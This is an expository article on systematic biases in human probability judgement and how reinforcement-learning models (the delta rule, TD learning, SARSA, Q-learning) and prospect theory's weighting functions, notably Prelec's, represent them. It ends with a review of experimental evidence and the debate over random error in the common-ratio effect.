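# Biases in Human Probability Judgement and How to Model Them in Learning Agents

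## Judging the chance of success, and how a learning algorithm represents it

A probability judgement is a person's stated estimate of how likely an event is, such as a climber's guess that she has a 70% chance of reaching the summit today. Psychologists and economists have studied these judgements and related choices for decades, and some of the errors they find go in the same direction across people. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, provides formulas for updating an estimate after each success or failure. Researchers have used these formulas to predict human judgements and choices, and some have altered them to reproduce the errors as well.

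### Where a probability comes from

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A bet on a roulette wheel is a risk because its odds are known. Whether customers will want a product unlike anything on sale is uncertain, because people can guess a probability but have no known odds or record of similar products to base it on.

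Knight also distinguished between two kinds of risk, as Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010) point out. A gambler can work out the odds of a fair die from its shape, while an insurer has to count past fires. Hau and his co-authors liken the first case to what psychologists call decisions from description, in which people are told the probabilities, and the second to decisions from experience, in which people see only a run of outcomes. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, gives reading about a medicine's side effects as an everyday example of description and beta testing software as one of experience. Both routes can in principle lead to the same knowledge and so to the same decision, but in practice the choices differ systematically, so findings about stated odds may not apply to people who learn by doing.

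Learning from outcomes tends to start close to Knight's uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, and move towards risk, where they are known. After three attempts at a task, a person has some evidence about the chance of success, but too little to estimate it precisely.

### What people say and what their choices imply

Researchers can estimate how likely people think an event is by asking them or by observing their choices, and the two methods can give different numbers.

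The standard account of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory. It scores an option by taking each possible outcome x, multiplying its utility u(x) by its probability p, and adding up:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Utility is how much an outcome matters to the person, and it need not grow in proportion to money. Prospect theory, the rival account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is the influence that the probability has on a choice. A curve called the weighting function converts probabilities into decision weights.

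*Sample decisions with description and experience* (2022) includes a choice between $2 for sure and a 20% chance of $12. Suppose a person takes the $2, even though the gamble pays $2.40 on average. If every dollar matters equally to her, her decision weight w for the 20% chance must satisfy 12w < 2, so w is below 0.167. If asked how likely the gamble is to pay, she may well answer "20%", correctly. Her judgement of 0.20 is consistent with a decision weight below 0.167.

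That inference depends on the assumption about dollars, though. If her utility is instead the square root of the money, each extra dollar matters less than the last. The gamble then scores 0.2 × √12 = 0.69 with the probability at its full 20%, and the sure $2 scores √2 = 1.41, so she takes the $2 without underweighting the probability. One choice can't show which explanation is right. Researchers need many choices and an assumption about utility to estimate a decision weight, but they can learn someone's probability judgement by asking for it, if they have some trust in the answer.

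### What counts as a bias

A bias here is a systematic departure from a stated benchmark, meaning that the errors lean one way and don't average out. A person who guesses too high as often as too low has noisy estimates rather than biased ones.

The obvious benchmark for judging a repeated event is its observed frequency, so if the event happened 60 times in 100, the right answer is 60%. The benchmark for revising a belief given new evidence is Bayes' rule, which determines how far the belief should move. Suppose one machine part in ten is faulty, and a test flags 80% of faulty parts but also 20% of sound ones. Out of 100 parts, the test flags 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones, so the probability that a flagged part is faulty is 8/26, or about 31%. People who answer "80%" have ignored how rare faults are. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief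 updating*, describe this error, base-rate neglect, as giving too little weight to prior information. The benchmark for choices is expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability, so any decision weight that differs from the probability is a departure from the benchmark.

Anyone who calls a probability judgement biased has to name the benchmark, because the same judgement can be too low by one benchmark and correct by another. Suppose someone has succeeded in all three of her attempts and estimates her chance of succeeding next time at 80%. She is too pessimistic compared with the observed frequency of 100%, but a Bayesian who started by treating every possible chance of success as equally plausible would also estimate exactly 80%.

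Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies. A person is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the ones she calls 20% likely about 20% of the time, and so on along the scale. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

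Brier score = average of (f − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Suppose five attempts at a task go success, success, failure, success, failure. Ana says 60% before every attempt, Ben says 90% every time, and Cleo says 80% before each success and 20% before each failure. Ana's score is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36)/5 = 0.24. Ben's is 0.33 and Cleo's is 0.04.

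Ana is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the attempts succeeded. Cleo is not: everything she called 80% likely happened, and nothing she called 20% likely did. She still has much the best score, because she can tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one and Ana cannot. A bias of the kind that Ben has, an overconfidence that never lets up, shows in both measures. (Five attempts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration in practice.)

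### The delta rule

None of this explains how a person arrives at 60% or 90% in the first place. The simplest serious proposal is the delta rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Keep one running estimate, V, and after each outcome r move it a fixed fraction of the way towards what happened:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow reads "becomes". V is the current estimate, r is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and r − V is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the estimate led one to expect. The fraction α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. With the same five outcomes, a starting estimate of 0.5 and α = 0.2, the arithmetic goes like this:

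| Attempt | Outcome r | V before | Error r − V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | +0.500 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.600 | +0.400 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.680 | −0.680 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.544 | +0.456 | 0.635 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.635 | −0.635 | 0.508 |

The failure on the third attempt moves the estimate further than the success on the second did, because the estimate had risen by then and a failure was more surprising. The estimate ends at 0.508, although three of the five attempts succeeded. If the same outcomes occur in reverse order, so that the two successes come last, it ends at 0.626. Later outcomes count for more, and the learning rate determines how quickly the influence of earlier ones fades.

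A modeller can compare V directly with the probabilities people state, but if people only make choices, say between two slot machines, the model also needs a rule that turns values into choices. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, pair the delta rule with softmax, which makes the higher-valued option more likely to be chosen, but not certain. A parameter called the inverse temperature sets how strongly choices depend on value. When it is 10, a person who values two machines at 0.6 and 0.5 picks the higher-valued one about 73% of the time; when it is zero, she picks at random.

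### When success takes several steps

The delta rule suits tasks where the outcome of each attempt is known immediately. In many tasks, the outcome comes only after a series of actions, as when a chess player makes forty moves and then loses. Reinforcement learning describes such tasks with a few terms. The state, s, is the current situation, such as a position on a map. An action, a, is something one can do in that state. A reward, r, is a number that arrives after the action, and s′ is the state that follows. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. A policy is a way of choosing actions in each state.

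Temporal-difference learning adapts the delta rule to this setting. It keeps an estimate V(s) for every state, and after each step it updates the state just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The only new part is γV(s′), the discounted estimate for the next state. It stands in for the rewards still to come, so the learner can revise its estimate for the current state without waiting for the episode to end.

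A counter starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right with equal chance. Leaving the row on the right counts as success and gives a reward of 1, while leaving on the left gives 0. With no discounting (γ = 1), the true value of each square is the probability of success from there, which is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6 from left to right. An algorithm that learns these values is therefore learning probabilities of success. With discounting, the value also depends on how long success takes. At γ = 0.9, a state from which success is certain but three moves away has a value of only 0.81, so a modeller has to convert discounted values to get probabilities.

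If every square starts with an estimate of 0.5, α is 0.1, and the first run ends in success, only the rightmost square's estimate changes, rising to 0.55. The others stay the same because each matched the estimate for the next square. When a later run moves onto the rightmost square from the square to its left, the estimate for that left-hand square rises to 0.505. The effect of an outcome spreads backwards one step at a time in this way, unless the modeller adds an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states that lets one outcome update several of them.

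To choose well, a learner needs values for actions as well as for places. Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. Two algorithms learn it, and they differ in a single term. SARSA takes its name from the sequence it uses (state, action, reward, state, action):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action that the learner actually takes next. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whatever the learner goes on to do:

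Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where "max" picks out the largest of the Q values in the next state. Suppose a courier takes the ring road, an action with a current value of 0.5, and reaches a bridge with no reward so far. From the bridge she can take a tunnel, value 0.8, or a shortcut, value 0.3, and she takes the shortcut. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, SARSA compares 0.5 with 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and lowers the ring road to 0.454. Q-learning compares it with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and raises it to 0.544. The same ride pushes the two estimates in opposite directions.

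In a well-known classroom example, a learner must cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start, and one move in ten is random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, so a random move occasionally sends the learner over. SARSA's values take these falls into account, so it settles on a longer path away from the edge and does better as long as the random moves continue. As models of a person, the two algorithms represent different hypotheses about whether people allow for their own future mistakes when they judge their chance of success.

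### Acting well and predicting people

Engineers designed these algorithms to act well, and judge them by the reward they collect. Psychologists use the same equations but test whether they reproduce what people do. If people in the cliff task walk close to the edge and fall, a model that does the same describes them better than one that avoids falling. *Optimal Decision-Making in Mixed-Agent Partially Observable Stochastic Environments via Reinforcement Learning* (Ceren, 2018), a doctoral dissertation that contains both kinds of work, calls them normative and descriptive reinforcement learning, respectively. What follows covers only the descriptive use.

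To describe how a person learns, a modeller gives the algorithm the outcomes she saw and searches for the parameter values that bring its predictions closest to what she said or chose at each point. Suppose someone sees the five outcomes above and states her chance of success after each one as 75%, 85%, 45%, 70% and 35%. For a delta rule that starts at 0.5, the squared differences between its predictions and her statements add up to 0.089 with α = 0.2 and 0.001 with α = 0.5, so α = 0.5 describes her better. This would be true even if the true chance were always 60%, although moving halfway towards each new outcome would then be a poor way to estimate it.

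A good fit alone is limited evidence for a model. Wilson and Collins insist on comparing a favoured model with alternatives that could plausibly fit better, and their examples range from modelling someone who presses buttons at random to modelling someone who tends to repeat earlier choices. The delta rule itself is open to challenge. LaFollette et al., in *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, found a nonlinear rule that predicted behaviour better than the classical models in eight of nine published datasets.

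Ceren studied a game in which people repeatedly stated the chance that a drone would reach its goal unseen. He modelled the players with temporal-difference learning, SARSA and Q-learning, and considered three biases. With subproportional weighting, scaling two probabilities down by the same factor brings the ratio of their weights closer to 1. With forgetting, past outcomes lose influence on present judgement. With spillover, part of the credit for an outcome goes to places, options or moments other than the one where it occurred.

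## Subproportional weighting of probabilities in prospect theory

The idea of subproportional weighting came from a pair of choices in *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979). In the first, 95 people chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, with nothing otherwise. The gamble pays 3,200 on average, but 80% of them took the sure money. In the second, also answered by 95 people, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

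The second problem differs from the first only in that both chances of winning are divided by four, from 100% to 25% and from 80% to 20%. The common-ratio effect is the switch from the safer gamble to the riskier one when both chances are reduced by the same factor. The French economist Maurice Allais published the first examples in 1953.

### Why no utility function fits both choices

Under expected utility theory, a person who takes the sure 3,000 must have a utility function u with

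u(3000) > 0.8u(4000) + 0.2u(0)

A person who prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000 must have

0.2u(4000) + 0.8u(0) > 0.25u(3000) + 0.75u(0)

Subtract 0.75u(0) from both sides of the second line and multiply by four, and it becomes

0.8u(4000) + 0.2u(0) > u(3000)

which is the first line with the sign reversed. The argument never uses the shape of u. A curved utility function can explain one cautious choice, but none can explain both of the majority choices here. If everyone obeyed the theory and chose without error, the same share of people would have taken the safer option both times. In fact the share fell from 80% to 35%.

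*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives an intuitive example of subproportionality. A person might prefer a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, yet prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. Each step halves the chance of winning, but the step from certainty to a coin toss feels enormous, while the step from two chances in a million to one feels negligible.

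### How prospect theory accommodates them

Prospect theory replaces utility with a value function v. This function applies to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, rather than to total wealth. It flattens out as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. A weighting function w turns probabilities into decision weights, rising from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. A gamble with a single prize x at probability p is worth w(p)v(x).

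With those two changes the contradiction goes away. The majority choice in the first problem requires w(0.8)v(4000) < w(1)v(3000), and the majority choice in the second requires w(0.2)v(4000) > w(0.25)v(3000). Together they say

w(0.8)/w(1) < v(3000)/v(4000) < w(0.2)/w(0.25)

The probability ratios 0.8/1 and 0.2/0.25 are equal, but the value function has to supply a number that lies between the corresponding ratios of decision weights, π(0.8)/π(1) and π(0.2)/π(0.25), where π(p) is the weight given to probability p. The weighting must therefore make π(0.2)/π(0.25) larger than π(0.8)/π(1).

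Regret theory is one alternative to weighting the probabilities. It assumes that people compare what each option would have paid under the same turn of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tested it on a related example from Allais. They gave 156 money managers two choices between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones. In the first choice, 68% preferred a guaranteed $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second choice was identical except that neither option paid anything below 30 points. Regret theory implies that this change can't alter anyone's preference, because it affects both options equally. But 77% now preferred the bet on $75,000, and 53% of the managers switched from the safer option to the riskier one. This result counts against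 regret as the explanation of Allais's example, though the study tested the related effect rather than the common-ratio effect itself.

### The cumulative version and its estimates

The 1979 theory can favor a clearly worse option because it gives each outcome its own weight w(p), and the weights for a gamble usually add up to less than 1. If w(0.5) = 0.45 and value equals money, a coin toss that pays 100 on heads and 101 on tails has a value of 0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 101 = 90.45. The formula therefore predicts that a person will prefer a sure 100, even though the coin toss can't pay less than 100. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people notice and discard obviously inferior options before they evaluate any gambles.

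al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, credit the economist John Quiggin with the solution, which is to apply w to the chance of getting at least a given amount. The chance of at least 101 is 0.5, so the 101 gets a weight of 0.45. The chance of at least 100 is 1, so the 100 gets what remains, w(1) − w(0.5) = 0.55, and the coin toss is worth 100.45. Tversky and Kahneman took this over in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. A gamble with one prize is still worth w(p)v(x), so the algebra of the common-ratio problems carries over unchanged.

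The 1992 paper also put numbers on the curves. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students, each for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer set of seven amounts then narrowed down the sum that was worth as much to her as the gamble. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, a 50% chance at $36 and a 95% chance at $78. To describe such answers, the paper used the formula

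w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

The median estimate of c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The value of a gain of x was x^0.88 and the value of a loss of x was −2.25x^0.88, so a loss counted 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman chose the weighting formula because it has a single parameter and fits well for probabilities between about 5% and 95%, and they gave no deeper reason for it. A model of people that uses 0.61 and 2.25 relies on medians from 25 students.

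### The definition

Kahneman and Tversky's two problems show the ratio of weights rising at one place on the scale. Subproportionality is the same property everywhere. Take any two probabilities with p greater than q, and any scaling factor s between 0 and 1. The weighting function is subproportional if

w(p)w(sq) > w(q)w(sp)

or, after dividing through, w(sq)/w(sp) > w(q)/w(p). The ratio on the right compares the weights of the two original probabilities, and the ratio on the left compares them after scaling. Both are below 1, so scaling down brings the ratio closer to 1. With p = 1, q = 0.8 and s = 0.25, it is exactly the condition that the common-ratio problems require. As al-Nowaihi and Dhami remark, the full property is quite strong, because it has to hold for every such pair and every factor.

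There is an equivalent way to put it that makes proofs much easier: w is subproportional when log w is a convex function of log p, meaning that the graph gets steeper to the right. To see why, take logs of the inequality and rearrange:

ln w(p) − ln w(sp) > ln w(q) − ln w(sq)

Multiplying a probability by s always subtracts the same amount from its log, so the distance from sp to p on a log scale equals the distance from sq to q. Each side of the inequality is therefore the rise in ln w over a step of the same length, and the rise is greater for the step that ends at the higher probability. For a continuous function, convexity means that the rises over equal steps keep growing.

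### Three properties that are easily confused with it

Estimated weighting curves tend to have several features that are easily conflated. People overweight small probabilities, so w(p) is above p near zero, which helps explain why lottery tickets sell. The curve has an inverse-S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter between. It crosses the diagonal, where w(p) = p, at a fixed point near one third. Prelec collected estimates of that point ranging from 0.30 to 0.39.

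The inverse-S shape concerns differences between weights, while subproportionality concerns their ratios. In an example that al-Nowaihi and Dhami take from Kahneman and Tversky, someone forced to play Russian roulette would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although each change lowers the probability of death by 1/6. So the curve is steeper at the end of the scale than in the middle. The example compares w(1/6) − w(0) with w(4/6) − w(3/6), so it doesn't directly show how the ratio of two weights changes when both probabilities are scaled down by a common factor.

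A weighting function can be subproportional without having any of the other three features. A made-up example is w(p) = (p + p²)/2. It gives every probability between 0 and 1 a weight below its true size, so it has no overweighting and no fixed point in that range. It curves upwards throughout, so it has no inverse-S shape. Yet w(0.8)/w(1) is 0.72 and w(0.2)/w(0.25) is 0.768, and the ratio rises in the same way whenever two different probabilities are scaled down by the same factor. If value equals money, v(3000)/v(4000) is 0.75, which lies between these two ratios. A person with this curve would therefore choose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000, as the majority did.

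A weighting function can also overweight small probabilities without being subproportional there. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula with c = 0.61 has the overweighting, the inverse-S shape and a fixed point at 0.34, but Prelec notes that it isn't subproportional at small probabilities. The ratio of w(0.01) to w(0.02) is 0.68, and when both probabilities are ten times smaller the ratio falls to 0.66, whereas subproportionality requires it to move closer to 1. The most widely known formula in prospect theory therefore lacks, for small probabilities, a property that the original theory introduced to explain its best-known puzzle.

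The features tend to occur together, and Prelec proves one reason why. If the common-ratio effect stays above some fixed minimum strength at every level of probability, the curve must overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The made-up function (p + p²)/2 need not have this shape because its common-ratio effect fades at tiny probabilities, where the function is almost exactly p/2, a straight line.

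### Prelec's function

Prelec wanted a formula that had all of the observed features and followed from an assumption about preferences. He named this assumption compound invariance, and it concerns gambles in which a win requires several successes in a row.

Suppose a person is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. Expected utility would require 1/4 instead of 1/6, so she shows the common-ratio effect. If every win now requires two independent successes, each probability is squared. Some sum x, replacing the $10,000, will make her indifferent between x for sure and a 1/4 chance of $30,000. Compound invariance requires her to be indifferent between a 1/4 chance of x and a 1/36 chance of $30,000 as well. The same must hold for any number of required successes, and for other prizes and probabilities.

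Writing the indifferences as ratios of weights eliminates the prizes. The first two indifferences give w(1/2)/w(1) = w(1/6)/w(1/2), and this equality must still hold when each probability is squared, so w(1/4)/w(1) = w(1/36)/w(1/4). A rough derivation follows.

1. Write t for −ln p, which is 0 at certainty and grows as the event gets less likely, and write h(t) for −ln w(p). Equal ratios of weights become equal differences in h. Raising the probabilities to the power N multiplies every t by N.
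2. Compound invariance therefore means that equal differences in h remain equal when the same number multiplies every t. Prelec shows that if this holds for whole numbers it also holds for fractions, and by continuity for any positive number k.
3. For that to be true, h(kt) must be a constant multiple of h(t), where the constant depends on k. (It could also include an added constant, but h(0) = 0 because w(1) = 1, which rules that out.)
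4. The only continuous, increasing functions that behave in this way are powers, so h(t) = b·t^a, with a and b positive.

Turning h back into w gives w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a). Prelec adds one more condition, that the curve bends downwards wherever it overweights and upwards wherever it underweights. For a curve with a below 1, this forces b = 1 and leaves a function with one parameter:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

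Prelec presents the assumption as a particularly simple extrapolation from the common-ratio effect, not as a principle that people ought to obey. al-Nowaihi and Dhami support it by showing that it is equivalent to each of two other axioms, one from the psychologist Duncan Luce and one of their own. They also cite a comparison of many versions of cumulative prospect theory in which the most predictive one used Prelec's one-parameter function.

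### Why the exponent has to be below 1

The exponent a is the curvature parameter, and the function is subproportional only when a is below 1. The proof takes a few lines. Let P = −ln p, Q = −ln q and S = −ln s. Since p is greater than q, P is smaller than Q, and S is positive. Multiplying a probability by s adds S to its negative log. Put Prelec's function into the definition w(p)w(sq) > w(q)w(sp), take logs and rearrange, and the condition becomes

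(P + S)^a − P^a > (Q + S)^a − Q^a

Each side is the increase in t^a when t increases by S. The left side starts from the smaller number, P, so the inequality holds for all P, Q and S exactly when the slope of t^a falls as t increases. That slope is a·t^(a−1), which falls if a is below 1, stays constant if a is 1, and rises if a is above 1. So a below 1 gives subproportional weighting, a = 1 gives w(p) = p and leaves every ratio unchanged, and a above 1 reverses the inequality everywhere.

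| Exponent a | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) | w(0.8)/w(1) | w(0.2)/w(0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Prelec used a = 0.65 to show that his curve runs close to earlier estimates. The last two columns give the ratios from the common-ratio problems. With a = 0.65, these are 0.69 and 0.88. Tversky and Kahneman's value function gives a v(3000)/v(4000) of 0.78, which lies between them, so the model reproduces both majority choices. With a = 1.5, the order of the ratios reverses. With the same value function, the model now predicts that people take the gamble on 4,000 when the alternative is certain and the safer option when both chances are small, the opposite of what Kahneman and Tversky found. An exponent above 1 does occur in practice, among Ceren's fits to the drone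 game.

Every curve in the family passes through the same fixed point, 1/e or about 0.37, because −ln(1/e) is 1 and 1 to any power is 1. The slope there is a, so one can read the exponent off a graph. For a below 1, the ratio of the weights of two probabilities approaches 1 as both probabilities shrink towards zero in proportion, which matches the intuition that one chance in a million is as good as two. With a = 0.65, the ratio of w(0.01) to w(0.02) is 0.76, and the ratio of w(0.001) to w(0.002) is 0.79.

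### Curves with two parameters

With a single parameter, the curve has to cross the diagonal at 0.37 for everyone, so it can't fit a person who underweights nearly every probability. The two-parameter form from the derivation, w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a), can fit such a person because raising b lowers the whole curve. With a = 0.65, raising b from 1 to 1.2 lowers w(0.5) from 0.45 to 0.39 and moves the fixed point from 0.37 to 0.19.

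A subproportional curve stays subproportional when b changes, because b only raises every ratio of weights to the power b, and the larger of two ratios stays larger. When a is 1, the form reduces to w(p) = p^b. With b = 0.5, this is the square root of p, which overweights every probability between 0 and 1 but produces no common-ratio effect. Evidence that people overweight small probabilities is therefore not enough to show that their weighting is subproportional.

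The best-known rival with two parameters is the function that Richard Gonzalez and George Wu studied in 1999:

w(p) = d·p^c / [d·p^c + (1 − p)^c]

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. It raises the odds to the power c and multiplies the result by d, so the log odds of the weight are a linear function of the log odds of the probability. The parameter c sets how sharply the person distinguishes between middling probabilities, and d sets how high the curve lies overall. With c = 0.69 and d = 0.77, the curve crosses the diagonal at 0.30 and gives 0.67 and 0.86 for the two ratios in the common-ratio problems, so this formula too reproduces the majority choices.

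At small probabilities, this function has the same defect as the 1992 formula. The ratio falls slightly, from 0.628 for w(0.01)/w(0.02) to 0.622 for w(0.001)/w(0.002), whereas subproportionality requires it to rise. The difference hardly matters in the middle of the scale. When Prelec plotted his function against several published estimates, the curves nearly coincided. But a researcher who wants a single parameter to represent subproportional weighting, with a clear threshold at which the bias vanishes, has a good reason to choose Prelec's function over the other two.

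### Very small probabilities

None of these formulas works well for probabilities near 0 or 1. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky drew their curve with gaps at both ends, and wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". The cumulative version of the theory needs a continuous curve, so it has no gaps and can't represent people who ignore small risks. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami consider this a serious omission. They cite insurance experiments by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, in which the probability of a loss fell while the expected loss stayed the same. Below a certain probability, far fewer people bought cover. A curve that overweights events more strongly as they become rarer predicts that people would have been more willing to buy it.

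Ignoring small chances is also hard to reconcile with subproportionality. Suppose a person gives no weight to probabilities below one in a million, but some weight to anything above. If two probabilities shrink by the same factor until only the larger is above that threshold, the ratio of the smaller one's weight to the larger one's drops to zero instead of moving closer to 1. Subproportional weighting is therefore best treated as a description of how people handle probabilities large enough for them to notice. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami propose a composite of Prelec functions that can also describe people who ignore very unlikely events.

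### What prospect theory leaves to research on learning

Kahneman and Tversky gave their respondents the probabilities in writing. The 1992 version of the theory also covers events without stated odds, such as the bets on the Dow Jones, but it still describes a single choice and has no rule for how one outcome changes the next judgement. It therefore contributes only a weighting curve to a model of a learner.

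The delta-rule learner's estimate stood at 0.508 after five attempts. If she weighted that estimate as people weight stated odds, Prelec's function with a = 0.65 would turn it into a decision weight of 0.46. Prospect theory does not explain how she arrived at 0.508. The delta rule comes from research on learning, as do the models of forgetting and spillover, which both affect such estimates.

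## The experimental evidence for subproportional weighting

Economists have run well over a hundred versions of Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems. They disagree about how much of the shift towards the riskier option reflects people's preferences and how much is random error.

### How often the effect appears

*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025) reviews data from 39 articles, covering 143 experimental designs and 14,909 pairs of choices. (Kahneman and Tversky's own raw data are lost.) For each design, the review tested whether more people switched to the riskier option when both chances were scaled down (the common-ratio pattern) or to the safer one (the reverse). The common-ratio pattern was more common in 85 designs (59%) and the reverse in 15 (10%), while 43 showed no effect either way.

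Many of these articles were about other topics, such as smoking or politicians' decisions, so there is little reason to suspect that researchers published only designs that produced the common-ratio pattern. But the design strongly affected how often the pattern appeared. Each cut of 0.1 in the scaling factor made it about 5 percentage points more likely. Stating the chances plainly, instead of as frequencies or as a lottery within a lottery, made it 21 points more likely. The pattern was also more common when the smaller prize was close to the larger one, and when the prizes were large but hypothetical. With real money, it seemed to become rarer as the prizes grew, though that estimate is uncertain after accounting for similarities between studies from the same country.

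Blavatskyy and colleagues accept that 59% could count as strong evidence against expected utility, but they reserve judgement because the tally would have been different if researchers had favoured other designs.

### How random error can imitate the effect

People often choose differently when the same choice comes up again. The economist Graham Loomes pointed out in 2005 that this inconsistency can produce the common-ratio effect in someone whose preferences obey expected utility exactly.

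A cautious person choosing between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $50 might assign 30 units of utility to $30 and only 35 to $50. The gamble is then worth 0.8 × 35 = 28, or 2 less than the sure money. Dividing both chances by four makes the safer option worth 7.5 and the riskier one 7, so the difference shrinks to 0.5. Suppose her choices also include a random error, added to the difference each time and drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The error has the same spread in both cases, but it makes her pick the riskier option more often when the difference is only 0.5. The table also shows a risk-neutral person, for whom utility equals money.

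| Person | Lead of the safer option | Chooses it | Lead after scaling | Chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 − 28 = 2 | 84% | 7.5 − 7 = 0.5 | 60% |
| Risk-neutral | 30 − 40 = −10 | 0% | 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 | 11% |

If the cautious person's errors in the two choices are independent, she shows the common-ratio pattern 34% of the time and the reverse 10% of the time. A test that compares how often the two patterns occur, as the review's did, would find a common-ratio effect in a group of people like her and the reverse effect in a group of risk-neutral people. The direction of the effect produced by error depends on the prizes, so error alone may explain some of the variation in results between designs in the 143 experiments.

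### Asking for a price instead of a choice

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking people for amounts of money. With the prizes above, a person would first state the sure amount that she finds as good as an 80% chance of $50. She would then state the amount for which a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $50. Under expected utility the two amounts should match, because dividing both chances by four doesn't affect the comparison. Subproportional weighting makes the second amount larger. A person with a linear value function and Prelec's curve with an exponent of 0.65 would state $34 and then $44.

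Random error makes both answers less reliable, and may make one much less reliable than the other. But if the errors average zero dollars, they don't shift the averages, so a gap between the averages is evidence of a preference.

The online experiment, with 900 participants, found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. The same people also made ordinary paired choices, which showed how noise can create the common-ratio effect in people who lack the preference. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment by the same team. Noise again disturbed the choice between the scaled-down options more than the choice with a sure amount, so the mechanism in the table is real, whatever its size.

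### Errors in the prices, and a majority test

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that noise is a problem for prices too. If people make errors in judging utility, as in the table, the resulting errors in dollars need not average out.

Suppose her utility is the square root of money. An 80% chance of $50 has an expected utility of 0.8 × √50 = 5.66, which is the utility of $32. If she misjudges this expected utility by 0.3 in either direction, she says $35.48 or $28.70, which average $32.09. After the scaling, the same error shifts the utility of the price she names by 1.2, four times as much, because she would have only a quarter of the chance of receiving that price. She now says $47.02 or $19.86, which average $33.44. Her second price is therefore higher on average, even though her preferences obey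 expected utility.

This bias can't explain the 2024 result, because it pushes towards finding a common-ratio preference and the experiment found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove a more general result: if the size of the error can differ freely between the two tasks, some combination of error and risk aversion will produce any pair of average prices. McGranaghan and her co-authors had acknowledged the weakness of averages and also used a second test, which counts how often one price exceeds the other. The curvature of utility doesn't affect that count, but correlation between a person's two errors can.

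The reply also disputes the kind of error assumed in the table. If a person's utility function instead fluctuates from moment to moment, and she applies expected utility perfectly to whichever function she has at the time, scaling down the chances shrinks the error along with the lead, so the share choosing the safer option stays the same. Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider this the proper way to add randomness to expected utility, since each choice then obeys the theory. But the model is hard to reconcile with the finding that noise disturbs people's scaled-down choices more.

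Their preferred test works with either kind of error. It counts a common-ratio effect only if the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one. The cautious person in the table doesn't trigger it, because she chooses the safer option more than half the time in both choices. By this standard, 41% of the review's 143 designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 data, both figures are 10%.

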